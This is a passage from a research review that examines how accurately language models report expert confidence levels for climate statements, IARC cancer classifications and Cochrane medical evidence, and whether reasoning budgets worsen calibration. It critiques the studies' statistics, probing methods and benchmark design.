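Differences in the models' ability probably don't explain the contrast, because without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored less than 5 points higher than GPT-4o on ClimateX. Search might have found useful evidence that the IPCC's summary left out, but it would have needed to find a great deal of it.

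Choosing from a list of labels is also different from conveying the right confidence in prose. Lu asked the same models to write their own conclusions from the evidence, and had GPT-4o rate how appropriate the confidence levels were. The three models' average ratings were between 4.87 and 4.98, apparently out of 5. These models had picked the wrong label for at least a third of the conclusions, so GPT-4o's ratings were probably too lenient to be very informative.

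### When a user disagrees

Koneru and colleagues came closer to separating evidence from labels by adding material to the prompt in steps. The models first saw only the claim, then also a description of the evidence, then the main research gaps, and finally the assessment authors' explanation of their confidence. That explanation uses the standard confidence terms, so the last step largely reveals the answer, although one explanation can cover several claims with different confidence levels.

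In neutral conversations, more material usually improved accuracy. In other versions, the user disputed the right answer. In one of these, the user said that researchers had told them the confidence should be different, and always named a level at the far end of the scale from the correct one. The table shows accuracy for this version.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Authors' explanation added |
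|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Evidence alone made two of these four models more accurate and the other two less accurate. The authors' explanation improved the accuracy of all four by 23 to 36 percentage points, which supports the view that models are much better at reading a confidence level than at inferring one. The list of research gaps made three of the four less accurate. Koneru and colleagues suggest that uncertainties presented on their own give a model more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

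These models are small, and larger or newer ones may do better under pressure. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest in its family, reached 66.5% under the same pressure with the full material. But people who ask about climate change often state a view they already hold, and Mistral-7B's accuracy with only the claim fell from 52.9% to 4.3% when the user did this. A neutral test like ClimateX may therefore overstate how accurately models report confidence levels to such users.

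## Do the climate results hold for cancer hazards and medical evidence?

Several climate findings recur in medicine. Models have trouble recognising weak evidence, and they do far better when they can find the experts' answer than when they have to judge the studies themselves. The cancer results are harder to interpret because they come from one model and a list it has probably seen.

### Cancer hazards: judgement or recall?

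Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the IARC group of each of 1,053 agents. With thinking turned off, it was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% on ClimateX in the same mode. Some of this difference comes from the mix of labels. Answering "not classifiable" every time would score about 47% on the cancer set, while the best constant answer on ClimateX scores 33%. Gemini still beat the constant answer by more on cancer (20 percentage points) than on climate (8 points). The cancer set has no human score for comparison.

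The figures for the cancer set are probably higher because the IARC list is easier to memorise, though Lacombe and colleagues treat them as a sign that their results generalize beyond climate. The list is a single table of short names and groups, and news reports repeat the better-known entries. A model can recall that processed meat is in Group 1 without assessing the studies behind that classification. It could also do well on Group 3 by answering "not classifiable" whenever it barely recognises a name, because many agents are in that group for lack of research.

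Language models may answer medical questions more accurately when the evidence is widely cited. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used GPT-4o to turn the abstracts of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews into questions with three possible answers: yes, no and not enough evidence. They put the questions to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini without any sources. GPT-5 was right 59% of the time on the least cited reviews and 79% on the most cited. Older reviews have had more time to collect citations, but accuracy didn't rise steadily with age, so age doesn't explain the pattern. Better recall of well-known reviews may not fully explain it either, since heavily cited reviews may reach a clear "yes" more often, and GPT-5 did best on questions with that answer.

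Researchers could use IARC's 2019 rule change to separate recall from judgement, because some agents placed in Group 2A under the old rules would now normally go into 2B. They could give a model the current rules and ask it to classify these agents. A model that weighed the evidence would answer 2B instead of repeating the listed 2A. Agents that IARC classified after a model's training ended, such as cannabis smoking, would also help, but there are too few for a large test.

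With thinking turned off, Gemini overstated the experts' confidence by 15.6% on the cancer set and by 6% on climate. The scoring alone could explain this difference, even if Gemini is no less cautious about cancer. The study probably scored Group 3 as 0, the lowest level, so wrong answers about those agents can only be too high. For example, a model that classified 56% of the agents correctly and picked one of the four groups at random for the rest would be right about 67% of the time, as Gemini was. Its answers would be about 0.27 of a level too high on average.

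Gemini's 15.6% overstatement is 0.14 of a level if it is a percentage of the mean expert level, and 0.47 if it is a percentage of the full scale. Random guessing could account for all of it in the first case and a little over half in the second. A table of IARC's groups against Gemini's answers would settle how much is due to guessing, but the study gives only averages.

### Can models reach the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies?

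Recall should matter less when a model can read the evidence. Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models, most with 7 to 671 billion parameters, the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked for the reviewers' findings. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the 284 questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. On 53 of the questions, no model matched the reviewers.

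Accuracy rose with the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. It was lowest on questions where their answer was "uncertain effect", and every model did poorly on these. Even models that scored above 40% overall seldom gave that answer, and they often confused it with "no difference". Reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is weak, so the questions with the weakest evidence include more of the answers that models avoid.

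"No difference" means that two treatments work about equally well, while "uncertain effect" means that the studies can't show which works better. All 24 models missed this distinction on the question about daily COVID-19 testing in schools, where the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited a rate ratio of 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22, so infections could have been anywhere from 25% lower to 22% higher with daily testing. The model also used the result for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

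DeepSeek V3 could be too uncertain as well. One question was whether a surgical drain changes how often lymphocysts (pockets of lymph fluid) form. The model found conflicting results in two trials and answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference. Making a model more cautious would not help with questions like this, because answering them requires combining results from different trials.

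Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the reviewers' answer and 41% of the time when none did. But they decided whether a study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. If it could get the right answer from each study separately, we would expect it to get the right answer from all of them together. The results on "uncertain effect" are better evidence for their conclusion.

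Neither reasoning nor medical training consistently improved performance. DeepSeek V3 beat DeepSeek R1, its reasoning counterpart, but a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output beat the ordinary version. Medically trained models did no better than the general models they came from, and most did worse. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the medical models often failed to give any of the five allowed answers, which counted as an error, and OpenBioLLM 8B never gave a valid one.

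Polzak and colleagues also prompted models to summarise each study's design and population, grade the study using a table, and then answer from their summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%.

This result leaves open whether prompting can teach scepticism. The table grades studies mainly by type and puts randomized trials near the top, so it gives a model little basis for rating down a randomized trial with missing data. The summaries may also leave out details that a sceptical reader would need. A prompt that listed GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down would be a better test.

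### Do models know more than they state?

A model might register how strong the evidence is without putting it into words. Tayebi Arasteh tested this idea on 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six were medical and four were reasoning-distilled (mostly small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model). The study compares the grades that the models state with the grades that a linear probe, a simple classifier, can read from their internal activity. The probe works as follows:

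1. The researcher feeds a claim to the model and records its hidden state, h, at the claim's last token. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes. The model itself stays unchanged.

2. For each grade k, the probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights, w_k, and adds a constant, b_k. It then turns the four results into probabilities:

   p_k = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ exp(w_j · h + b_j), summed over the four grades j.

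3. A fitting procedure chooses the weights using 14,425 claims with known grades. Another 3,093 claims show which layer works best, and a final 3,093 provide the reported scores.

4. The most probable grade is the probe's answer. To rank claims, the researcher multiplies each probability by the grade's rank, from 1 to 4, and adds up the results. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for very low, low, moderate and high give a score of 2.4.

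Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models directly to rate the evidence for each test claim as high, moderate, low or very low. Six of the 22 gave no usable grades when given no examples, so the figures for stated grades exclude them. The table shows medians across models.

| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation with the assigned grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grade, no examples | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Stated grade, eight examples | 21.8% | 0.08 |
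| Linear probe | 47.0% | 0.37 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | None |

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that clinical models carry a signal of evidence strength that they don't express. The difference in accuracy between the probes and the models is weak support for this. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled claims and could learn that almost half were "low", while the models saw at most two examples of each grade. Always answering "low" would have been more accurate than 18 of the 22 probes.

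Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it gives no credit for matching how common each grade is, and the probe was clearly better on that measure. But the grades are a questionable standard, since nearly all of them just rank trials by software's estimates of their risk of bias. A model's input was only a short statement of the trial's findings, which seldom shows how well the researchers ran the trial. A specialist given the same text might not have matched the grades either.

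The probe also seems to rely on wording more than evidence. The word-based classifier already beat the probe, and adding the hidden states to it didn't improve the results for any of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh compared pairs of claims with different grades, the word-based score ordered them correctly 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the probe did, whether or not the claims had similar wording.

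If models represented evidence strength in a general way, a probe trained on one grading framework should work on another. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three frameworks in the corpus and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 0.52, where chance is 0.50. On clinical topics held out of training, the median was 0.58, but results for single topics ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The highest values came from topics whose claims had a single source and grade structure, so the probe could succeed by identifying the source.

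Decoding was slightly weaker in the reasoning-distilled models, with AUROC about 0.02 lower on average. In the Qwen3 family, it was strongest in the smallest model. Since the probe mainly picks up wording rather than understanding of evidence, these results may only mean that wording is easier to decode from the hidden states of small, simple models.

The study also reports that the models represent evidence strength and truth separately. On a set of claims designed to make the two independent, neither signal predicted the other. But the probe identified the grade almost perfectly on this set (0.999), probably because the high-grade and low-grade claims came from different sources. The test may therefore have separated source, rather than evidence strength, from truth. In another experiment, Tayebi Arasteh pushed six models' hidden states along the grade signal while they wrote. This changed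 their stated certainty no more than a push in a random direction did.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the probe to flag weakly supported claims for clinicians to check. The probe's median accuracy was 70.6%, but flagging every claim would have been 73% accurate, because 73% of the test claims had low or very low grades. The probe ranks claims somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.69), but a plain text classifier does about as well without access to the model.

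The study shows that these models' stated grades were almost useless for predicting the corpus's grades. It tested no frontier models, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of them.

### What do tests of newer models show?

No one appears to have published a comparison of GRADE ratings from a frontier model released in 2026 with reviewers' ratings. The closest result is for GPT-5, released in 2025. Wang and Chen asked it to classify the quality of evidence in Cochrane reviews from the question alone, and it chose the correct category out of five 38.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had generated the answer key from the abstracts, and a manual check found 86 of 100 items fully consistent, so errors in the key can explain only a small part of the low scores.

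GPT-5 did better on the reviews' main findings, at 67.8%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 60.6%. It recognised only 37% of the cases in which the review found too little evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" about 1,300 times, although only 1,054 questions called for it, and 30% of those answers were right. These figures suggest that GPT-5 expressed doubt often enough but was poor at telling which questions called for it, which was also GPT-4's main weakness on ClimateX. Wang and Chen instead suggest that GPT-5 tends to give confident answers and under-report uncertainty.

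*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) comes closer to the work of an IARC panel. It gave models 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Nobody has confirmed this link, so the models had no official classification to recall. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were significantly more lenient, and too often judged that a paper had met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Some of Gemini's overstatement on the IARC set may therefore be real, but it may not extend to other companies' models.

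That study's measure of agreement was lenient, however. The researchers added a model's answers to those of three experts and checked whether the average agreement between pairs fell. Only three of the six pairs include the model. If the experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and the model agreed with them 40% of the time, the average would fall only to 50%. The experts also agreed only weakly with each other, which made them a poor standard for judging the model. On multiple-choice questions, their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance much as kappa does, was 0.34.

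In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) tested whether models convey certainty correctly when they write an answer. Four open-weight agents searched the medical literature and answered 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Using recent reviews makes it less likely that the models saw the answers in training but doesn't rule it out, since 18 questions had the same answer in an earlier version of the review. Another language model graded the answers, partly on whether their wording matched the reviewers' certainty. High certainty called for a plain statement, moderate for "probably" or "likely", low for "may" or "might", and very low for "very uncertain".

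The wording was wrong in 19% to 33% of answers, depending on the agent, and too strong in 78% of those cases. If an agent had picked wrong levels at random, its wording would have been too strong only about 47% of the time, so these agents seem to tend to overstate. Physicians are still reviewing the grading criteria, but using a second grading model from another family did not change this result.

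The benchmark also checks the certainty level that an agent states, but it accepts answers within one level of the reviewers' rating. An agent that always answered "moderate" would meet this criterion on 55 of the 65 questions, so a high score does little to show that an agent can grade evidence. The wording criterion is much more informative.

Other studies of newer models test parts of the grading process. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 Pro judged risk of bias with 83% accuracy and outperformed human reviewers. Accuracy was measured against a hybrid of GPT and human judgements, which probably favoured GPT. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro applied a checklist for reporting observational studies. The models agreed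 completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items but less on complex methodological ones.

GRADE's developers are relying on written rules for now. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an official tool that applies decision rules under human oversight, with generative AI features to follow. Rules can work well on the parts of GRADE that depend on numbers. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) found that automated ratings matched reviewers' consensus on 96% of overall ratings where there was more than one study. But their system covered three GRADE domains, so the result doesn't show that rules can replace judgement in the others. Guyatt (2026) writes in *GRADE Meets AI* that no AI tool is yet trustworthy, affordable and easy enough to use for widespread adoption.

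### Which climate findings recur?

The evidence from medicine supports more of the climate findings than the evidence on cancer hazards does, mainly because more researchers have tested it.

| Climate finding | Cancer hazards | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models overstate weakly supported claims | Unclear, because the scale could cause it | Recurs |
| Ratings differ too little between weak and strong claims | Not reported | Recurs in heart guidelines |
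| Search helps mainly by finding the official answer | Untested | Recurs |
| Wording can reveal the label | Doesn't apply, because the items are names | Recurs |
| Accuracy falls when a user disagrees | Untested | Untested for evidence grades |

The finding about search has the best new support. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5 again about questions it had answered wrongly, this time giving it different texts to read. With the abstract of the review itself, it got 79% right. With up to three other relevant abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, it got 23%. With random abstracts it got 10%, which was within the variation expected from asking again. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the answer rather than finding evidence, a distinction the climate search experiment didn't make.

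Gumus found the same pattern in agents that ran their own searches. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases when agents had read the Cochrane review and in 29.8% when they had never retrieved it. In a separate test, Gumus hid the review and limited searches to research available when the reviewers did their own search. Average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 when agents could find the review to 0.32–0.57 in this test. A limit on how many steps the agents could take also affected the lower scores, so they don't measure judgement alone.

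Ratings are also flat for guidelines from the American Heart Association, which grade evidence from A (several randomized trials) to C (limited data or expert opinion). On a scale from 1 to 5, a model in Wang and Chen's study rated level A recommendations about 4.1 to 4.2 on average and level C recommendations about 3.6 to 3.8. The model ranked the two levels correctly, but a reader would see little difference between strong trial evidence and expert opinion.

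Results also vary widely within medicine. In the tests by Polzak and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 28% in psychology and neurology to 63% in oncology and haematology. That 35-point difference is larger than the gap between Gemini's climate and cancer scores. So a good result in one specialty is weak evidence about another, let alone about health in general.

Public health guidance has had the least testing. GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the 108 Cochrane reviews that Wang and Chen classed as public health, close to its overall average, but that score measures accuracy on the reviews' findings, not on how certain the reviewers were. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a newer benchmark, has the same limitation because it uses the reviewers' conclusions as the answers. It draws on 9,107 Cochrane reviews and will add new ones as they appear. Adding the reviewers'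 GRADE ratings to questions like these would give researchers a large, regularly updated test of how well frontier models assess the strength of evidence.

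## Does a larger thinking budget worsen calibration in climate and cancer hazards?

Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated experts' confidence more with thinking on than with it off, for both climate statements and cancer hazards. The same experiment gives much weaker evidence that calibration keeps getting worse as the thinking budget grows. Most of the worsening occurred at very small budgets, and accuracy on climate statements ended where it had started.

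### What happened at each budget?

Lacombe and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at thinking budgets from 0 (off) to the maximum of 24,576 tokens. The model labelled the ClimateX test statements and the IARC agents. The researchers calculated its accuracy and how far its average answer exceeded the experts' average level. They call this difference "overconfidence", but it measures agreement with the experts' confidence, not whether the model's confidence matches how often it is correct.

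| Measure | Thinking off | Small budgets | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate accuracy | 41.7% | 45.0% at 64–192 tokens, 35.7% at 768 | 41.7% |
| IARC accuracy | 66.9% | 62.4% once thinking began | 62.2% |
| Climate overstatement | 6% | 21.3% at 384 tokens | Graph only |
| IARC overstatement | 15.6% | 35.6% at 320 tokens | Graph only |

On climate, the model got ten more statements right with the best small budget than with no thinking. Accuracy fell beyond 256 tokens and recovered slowly only past 8,192. The final score equals the starting score to one decimal place, although Lacombe and colleagues describe it as slightly higher. On cancer, the model got 47 more agents wrong as soon as thinking was turned on, and raising the budget to the maximum added only two more errors. The decline seems to come from turning thinking on rather than from thinking for longer.

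The study concludes that extended reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration. That is too strong a description of the accuracy results, since accuracy rose, fell and recovered on climate and stayed almost level on cancer after the first drop. *Think with Moderation* makes the milder claim that larger budgets bring diminishing and even negative returns, which fits the climate results better. Lacombe and colleagues quote increases in overstatement only up to 384 and 320 tokens, less than 2% of the maximum. If overstatement had kept growing, they would probably have quoted the figure at the maximum.

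### Percentages of what?

Only one base for the overstatement percentages is plausible. If the 35.6% on the IARC set were a share of the full 3-point scale, Gemini's answers would have been 1.07 levels too high on average. Only about 38% of its answers were wrong, so those would have averaged about 2.8 levels too high, when the largest possible error is three. In nearly all its mistakes, Gemini would have had to call an unclassifiable agent a proven carcinogen, which isn't believable.

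The percentages are therefore almost certainly relative to the experts' average level, which is 1.5 on ClimateX and about 0.9 on the IARC set. Measured in levels, overstatement rose from 0.09 to 0.32 on climate and from about 0.14 to 0.31 on cancer, so it peaked at about the same point in both fields. Cancer looks much worse in percentages only because the experts' average is lower there.

Lacombe and colleagues also report an overstatement of 0.265 of a level at 64–192 tokens, the budget with the best climate accuracy. About three-quarters of the rise in overstatement had already happened by that point. A developer who chose a budget by accuracy alone would have picked one with almost three times the overstatement measured without thinking.

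### Which changes are larger than chance?

A 95% interval for accuracy p on n questions, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 41.7% on 300 statements, this gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about 7.9 points if they are treated as coming from separate tests. Both the early gain of 3.3 points and the fall of 6.0 points from no thinking to the lowest score are within that margin.

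The 9.3-point fall from the highest score to the lowest is outside the margin, but the researchers picked those two points after seeing the whole curve. The study mentions nine budgets by number, and nine runs with the same true accuracy and independent errors would have an average gap of about 8 points between the best and the worst. The gap expected by chance should be smaller here, because every run used the same statements. The low scores also seem to have lasted over a wide range of budgets, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single bad run.

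A paired test would settle much of this, because it looks only at the statements whose result changed. Let b be the number that the model got right only with thinking off, and c the number it got right only at the larger budget. McNemar's test, in the form that *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, uses, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Gemini got 18 fewer climate statements right with 768 thinking tokens than with no thinking. If 60 answers changed, with 39 becoming wrong and 21 becoming right, χ² is 17² / 60 = 4.8, which is significant. If 100 changed, with 59 becoming wrong and 41 becoming right, χ² is 2.9, which isn't. The published accuracies would be the same in both cases.

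Testing many budgets also calls for a correction, since each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), one model was right on 17 cases that another got wrong, and wrong on 6 that the other got right. The p-value was 0.035 before correction for four comparisons and 0.104 after.

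Without Gemini's individual answers, we can only estimate how many results changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. The last column of the table applies this rule of thumb. The two columns before it show the largest number of results that could have changed with the difference still being significant, first when it is tested as a single comparison and then as the strongest of eight.

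| Comparison with thinking off | Net change | Limit, one comparison | Limit, eight comparisons | Expected by Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, best small budget | +10 | 20 of 300 | 10 of 300 | 73 |
| Climate, 768 tokens | −18 | 74 of 300 | 38 of 300 | 74 |
| IARC, once thinking began | −47 | about 550 of 1,053 | about 280 of 1,053 | 235 |

The early climate gain is almost certainly indistinguishable from chance. The climate drop is borderline significant as a single comparison and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It could still be real, because one model's answers at two budgets probably agree more than the answers of two different models. The cancer drop is significant both before and after correction, so it is the best-supported change in accuracy.

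The rise in overstatement is statistically stronger than the changes in climate accuracy. Gemini's average rating rose by about 0.23 of a level on climate and 0.17 on cancer. Even if its answers were as spread out as the experts' labels, the margins of error on those increases would be about 0.15 and 0.09, and both increases would remain significant after correcting for eight comparisons. Thinking seems to have raised this model's ratings.

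Lacombe and colleagues could run the paired tests on the answers they already have. They calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping (recomputing scores on random resamples of the results), but they report no paired comparisons. For a new experiment, Miller recommends collecting several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the overall score.

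To make their results reproducible, Lacombe and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can turn random variation on each question into larger fixed differences between questions. Adding the 7,794 statements that ClimateX holds outside its test set would cut the margin of error on a single accuracy score to about 1 point.

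### A budget is a cap

The horizontal axis of the sweep shows the maximum amount of thinking the researchers allowed. The study doesn't report how many tokens Gemini actually used, although Google's API returns that number with each answer.

The largest budgets may therefore have made little difference. In an example on a later version of Google's *Thinking* page, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 886 thinking tokens to solve a simple quadratic equation. If labelling one sentence takes a similar number, the model would almost never reach a cap of 8,192, and raising the cap to 24,576 would change nothing. A cap of 768, however, could cut the model off partway. The low point would then come from interrupted reasoning rather than too much reasoning, and accuracy would recover once the model had room to finish. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check using token counts.

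It is also possible that all the budgets from 64 to 768 tokens were the same setting. An early version of Google's *Thinking* page, for its cloud service Vertex AI, states that the interface reset any budget from 1 to 1,023 tokens to 1,024. Google's *Gemini thinking* page from the same period, which covers the company's other interface for developers, mentions no such minimum, and Lacombe and colleagues don't say which interface they used. If they used Vertex AI, the highest and lowest climate scores differ only by chance, and the sweep shows the effect of turning thinking on but almost nothing about small budgets.

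### Why might thinking raise the ratings?

Lacombe and colleagues suggest that longer chains of thought may introduce spurious rationales or circular reasoning. If so, a model that reasons for longer would generate more bad reasons to believe a claim and treat them as evidence. This is plausible, but they present no chains of thought to support it. If the explanation were right, accuracy should also keep falling as the chains get longer, which didn't happen in either field.

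The cancer results hint at a more specific explanation. With thinking on, random guessing on unfamiliar agents could account for all of Gemini's overstatement, which was about 0.31 of a level. With thinking off, guessing would have produced an overstatement of 0.27, but the actual figure was only 0.14. Perhaps Gemini labelled unfamiliar agents "not classifiable" when thinking was off, and thinking then produced a reason to move them up, such as a resemblance to a known carcinogen. Thinking could also have lowered accuracy by moving the model away from labels it had memorised, since the IARC set rewards recall.

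A table of Gemini's labels with thinking on and off would show whether the agents that moved up were mostly from Group 3. Researchers could then read Google's summaries of the model's thoughts for the claims that moved and check whether later steps added new evidence or only restated earlier ones.

Comparisons between models don't suggest that reasoning itself worsens calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model whose thinking users can't turn off, had the highest climate score among the study's general models without search. Its overstatement was 0.066 of a level, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. It also overstated less than Gemini 2.5 Flash with no thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that a reasoning model can overstate very little. Lu's reasoning models also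 did better than GPT-4o when given the evidence, and Yoon and colleagues found that confidence became more accurate as models reasoned on other tasks.

### Does the result hold for other models?

The sweep covers a single model, so it can't show whether reasoning models in general behave this way. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested a similar idea on Llama models, using 47 questions designed to mislead a hasty reader and thinking budgets of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. They theorize that a model settles on an answer early and conditions everything it writes afterwards on that answer, so its reasoning becomes more consistent and its confidence rises whether or not the answer is right.

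The study's data don't support the theory well. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 73% to 65% between the light and medium budgets, but ECE improved from 0.104 to 0.050, then to 0.015 at the heaviest budget. The study also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. Only 574 of 1,368 requests produced usable answers, and the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, has results only without reasoning. The study tested correctness calibration, so even a clean result would have been indirect evidence about expert labels.

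The original sweep is now harder to repeat exactly because Google's API has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is still available and accepts thinking budgets from 512 to 24,576 tokens, so researchers can use it to test whether accuracy dips and recovers in the same range.

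## Why do studies disagree on whether reasoning improves calibration?

Studies disagree mainly because they use different tasks and measures of confidence. Reasoning usually improves correctness calibration on tasks where it produces many more right answers. It can also lower a model's stated confidence if the model weighs alternatives. It helps less reliably on questions that a model can answer only from memory, and it often makes token probabilities less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. None of these studies tested whether a model's confidence matches that of experts, so they contradict the climate and cancer results less directly than they seem to.

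### What did the main studies find?

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary models from the same four families. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets tested factual knowledge, and four contained harder multiple-choice questions. They reported that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the trivia set TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for the ordinary model GLM-4.

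That count needs two corrections. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart on one mathematics set (0.105 against 0.094), which makes a fourth exception. The figures for Qwen3 with thinking on are also identical to those for another model, QwQ, in all 24 places, so Qwen3's reported fall in ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.207 to 0.063, may be a copying error. Without Qwen3's six comparisons, 26 of 30 still favour reasoning. In a separate test, where models stated their confidence only in words, Qwen3's figures differ from QwQ's, and turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079.

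Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets. Their main conclusion is that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but accuracy and calibration both improved on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where accuracy rose only a little.

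The clearest sign of growing overconfidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, where ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the average confidence, and any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. The same rise on questions the model got right would count as an improvement. The result is still a concern for users, who can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, but it doesn't show that calibration worsened overall.

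A third study, *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), found both patterns. It compared ordinary models with versions trained on long chains of thought from a stronger model, and with versions that had further reinforcement learning. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, ECE fell from 0.752 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.240 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.183 for Skywork-32B, which had the extra reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, ECE rose from 0.623 for the Qwen model to 0.702 for the R1-Distill model, but was 0.624 for Skywork.

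Yoon and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and found the reasoning model better calibrated on factual questions. Because the same two models gave opposite results on two sets of factual questions, the choice of models can't explain that disagreement.

### Better answers or more modest confidence?

An overconfident model's ECE can fall because its accuracy rises or because its confidence falls. We can roughly separate these two effects using the published figures. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Otherwise, that sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The table gives this sum for Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using results from Zeng and colleagues for the first three sets and from Yoon and colleagues for the last two.

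| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 10% → 66% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 85% → 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% → 63% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 81% → 84% |
| SuperGPQA | 31% → 48% | 0.446 → 0.352 | 76% → 83% |
| TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 85% → 77% |
| NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 81% → 69% |

On the three harder sets, the reasoning model was probably slightly more confident than the ordinary one. Its calibration improved because it got far more questions right. On AIME, it was much more accurate than the ordinary model and no less confident.

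Results on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, are better evidence that reasoning can improve confidence itself. Accuracy hardly changed on either, while estimated confidence fell by 8 points on TriviaQA and 13 on NonambigQA. The GLM pair is even clearer evidence, because the reasoning version was less accurate on NonambigQA (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246), so its confidence probably fell by more than its accuracy did.

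The same explanation accounts for part of the result from Mei and colleagues. With more reasoning effort, models got more answers right on GPQA, so high confidence was more justified. On SimpleQA, a model mostly either remembers the fact or doesn't, so its confidence rose with few additional right answers to support it.

Most results from a test of two newer models also fit the distinction between recall and multi-step problems. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, let them answer it, and then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows the ECE of their estimates before and after the attempt.

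| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.071 → 0.077 |
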